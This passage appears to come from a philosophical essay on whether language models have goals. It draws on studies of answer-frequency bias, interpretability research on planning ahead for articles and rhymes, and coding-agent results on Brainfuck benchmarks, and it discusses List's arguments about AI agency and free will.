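| Counting the letters in a list | GPT-4 | 97% (the answer is 30) | 17% (the answer is 29) |
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding the cipher | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Decoding the cipher | o1 | 92% | 47% |

Bayesian reasoning explains why this might happen. Suppose that GPT-4's processing of a list favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1, but that 30 occurs five times as often in text. Multiplying the two gives odds of 5 to 3 in favour of 30, the wrong answer. If reasoning in steps strengthened the evidence for 29 to 20 to 1, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of 29. Answers that are more common in text would still have an advantage, but it would change the outcome less often.

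Both models are now old, and newer studies give more mixed evidence. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items. Half of the measured limits were 50 items or fewer, and the highest was 627. Beyond a model's limit, its most inaccurate answers tended to be round numbers, as expected if it were biased toward common answers. But 32 of one model's 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, which a general bias toward common numbers would not explain.

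Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, looked instead at the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Across different questions in a test, answers with a higher probability were often more likely to be correct. But when a model answered the same question repeatedly, the probability was a poor guide to which answer was right. The plausibility of what a sentence describes can also affect accuracy. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on complicated sentences describing either plausible or implausible events. On one set of hard questions, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove the effect of plausibility.

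Someone who knew only that GPT-4 was "trying to count the letters" would have expected it to do equally well on lists of 29 and 30. McCoy and colleagues predicted its performance better because they knew the training objective. Informational independence therefore fails here, much as it does when a doctor uses a dose of medicine to predict how fast a patient will move. But the mistakes are weak evidence that GPT-4 lacks goals. Ku and colleagues point out that people, too, are more likely to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion. We don't infer from this that people never aim to reason correctly.

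### Looking ahead to a word

Researchers have found that some networks consider more than the next token, even though the training objective scores one token at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a strict standard for planning. A state inside the model must represent a later word, cause the model to produce that word, and cause it to write something beforehand that prepares for the word.

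Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models of several sizes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before producing the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. To study how it did this, they used transcoders, which are helper networks that redescribe a layer's activity as a list of features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each ideally stands for one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article.

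Hanna and Ameisen then switched those features off where a model had succeeded, and it became less likely to choose "an". Where it had failed, they raised the features to five times their usual strength, and it became much more likely to get "an" right. The effect was much weaker when they held all the other features fixed, so most of it passes through intermediate features concerned with choosing the article, rather than through a direct learned association between the "accountant" features and "an".

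Longer plans are rarer. In rhyming couplets, a model could choose its rhyme at the start of the second line and build the line towards it, or write most of the line and look for a rhyme near the end. Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku settled on "rabbit" early and wrote a line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models mostly looked for a rhyme near the end. When they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% success at rhyming without this intervention. But the words leading up to the rhyme did not make the new one any easier to reach.

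Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models. In the largest model of each family, a simple statistical readout could recover information about the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. To find out whether the model used it, they copied that activity from a run with one rhyme into a run with another:

| Model | Second lines that switched to the other rhyme |
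|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 63%, at the most effective layer |
| Qwen3-32B | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Almost none |

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, but the difference between the models is large. Qwen3 and Llama kept relying on the last word of the first line. Their line breaks contained information that had almost no effect on the rhyme, like the transistors that tracked the brightness of a game's screen without controlling it.

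All these models learned by predicting the next token, yet they produce rhymes in different ways, so the training objective doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. It doesn't rule out looking ahead either, since a network that anticipates "accountant" will predict "an" better. But the experiments found much less than a lasting goal. A representation of "accountant" influences the choice of one article and then has no further effect, whereas a thirsty person who finds the cup empty still wants water and walks to the tap.

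### From predicting text to acting on results

The first stage of training puts little pressure on a network to look far ahead, because its mistakes don't change the text that follows. If it wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", the training passage still supplies "an" and continues. In reward training, the model usually has to continue from its own words, and its score depends on the result. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on models to plan, though they did not test it.

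In *Predictive Minds*, Jan Kulveit (2023) argued that the language models of the time fitted the theory of active inference, except that they had no tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects. Kulveit thought the loop might soon close. Models might then become more aware of themselves and try to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

Coding agents now have such a loop. They write a program, run it, read the output and revise. Two studies of Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with only eight commands, show how much it can matter. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested models on 80 short problems that the best of them could all solve in Python. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave agents the same problems along with files, an interpreter and as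 many trial runs as they liked. GPT-5.4 took part in both:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a program in one go from the language's documentation | 2 |
| Revise it up to five times after seeing what it did | 5 |
| Run as many trials as needed, but write only in Brainfuck | 29 |
| Do the same, and also write Python programs that generate Brainfuck | 79 |

The two studies also differed in other ways, so the loop may not account for the whole improvement. The loop also isn't enough by itself, since a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved only 4 problems with the same tools. Still, anyone who judged GPT-5.4's potential by the first row would have badly underestimated the system in the last row.

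The agents' behaviour also looks more like the pursuit of a goal. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. The agent then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed. Nobody had told it to use this method. "It is trying to pass the tests" explains the handwritten program, the change of method and the second submission, even though they have little in common as text.

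This supports Kulveit's forecast that the loop would close, but not the idea that the agents would try to reduce prediction error. An agent that cared only about accurate predictions could submit nonsense and correctly predict that it would fail. A defender of active inference could reply that the agent predicts success so firmly that it has to bring it about. As with the dark room, that reply requires an independent way to measure the prediction. Without one, it is simpler to say that training by reward produced a system that pursues success.

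### Does the mechanism rule goals out?

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system's algorithm cannot settle whether it has goals. List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat the system as an agent with beliefs and goals, alternatives to choose from, and control over what it does. A system that meets all three conditions has free will in a practical sense. List thinks we already have good reasons to treat many AI systems as agents, because describing only their low-level algorithms would miss what they can do. Good reasons to take the intentional stance toward a system can be evidence that it is an agent without being what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

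As in the argument about people in a deterministic world, List places the alternatives at the level of the system's goals, not in the random choice of tokens. The objections to that argument apply equally to machines, but someone can reject the argument and still accept that a machine has goals.

To test for control, List uses the two tests that he and Menzies applied to the monkey's intention. Researchers can run both inside language models. Switching off a model's internal representation of "accountant" makes "an" less likely, as the test of absence requires. The evidence from rhymes is weaker for the test of presence, because strengthening a new rhyme changed the ending less than half the time, although this was a crude way to implant a plan.

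List describes two reasons sceptics give for refusing to attribute goals to language models. One is that the models are "just mechanistic devices", whose algorithms leave no room for intentions. List answers that a low-level description of a system does not make a high-level one false. People have a complete biological description too, so if the sceptics' argument worked, it would also show that people have no goals.

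The other reason to doubt that a language model has goals is harder to dismiss. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they string words together according to statistical patterns. A model may answer the same question differently depending on the user or the wording, in which case it may have nothing stable inside it that corresponds to a belief or a goal. The finding that two tokens can switch a model into careful reasoning adds to this worry, as does role play. If a model writes as a ruthless salesman in one conversation and a patient teacher in the next, we can predict the change by assuming that it continues the text in character, but not by assuming that it wants to make a sale.

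List replies with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system might form beliefs because they help it predict text. For example, someone predicting the next move in a written chess game would benefit from keeping track of the board. Whether a particular model has such beliefs is then largely an empirical question. This seems right, and it applies to goals as well. List adds that people will want machines whose behaviour they can explain by goals. That is a reason to build such machines, but not evidence that anyone has built one.

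Even if a model has goals, they may not be the ones a person would have in its place. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models chose differently from people in a task where learners choose their own goals. An observer should therefore infer a model's goals from how it behaves when circumstances change, not from what a person would want.

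An experimenter could secretly swap the meanings of two Brainfuck commands to test whether an agent pursues working programs or only reproduces familiar code. An agent that pursued working programs would notice the wrong output, work out what had changed and write differently, instead of repeating code that no longer worked. The experimenter could then ask for the shortest working program to see whether the agent's methods changed with its task.

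A sceptic could object that a good enough predictor of what programmers write would also pass this test, because programmers write about finding and fixing faults. That may be true, but a system that predicts what someone pursuing a goal would do next, does it, and keeps adjusting as the results come in will act as the goal would lead us to expect. Calling this process prediction is then no reason to deny that the system has the goal. A better reason would be that the system gave up, or began to pursue something else, whenever the experimenter reworded the request without changing the task.
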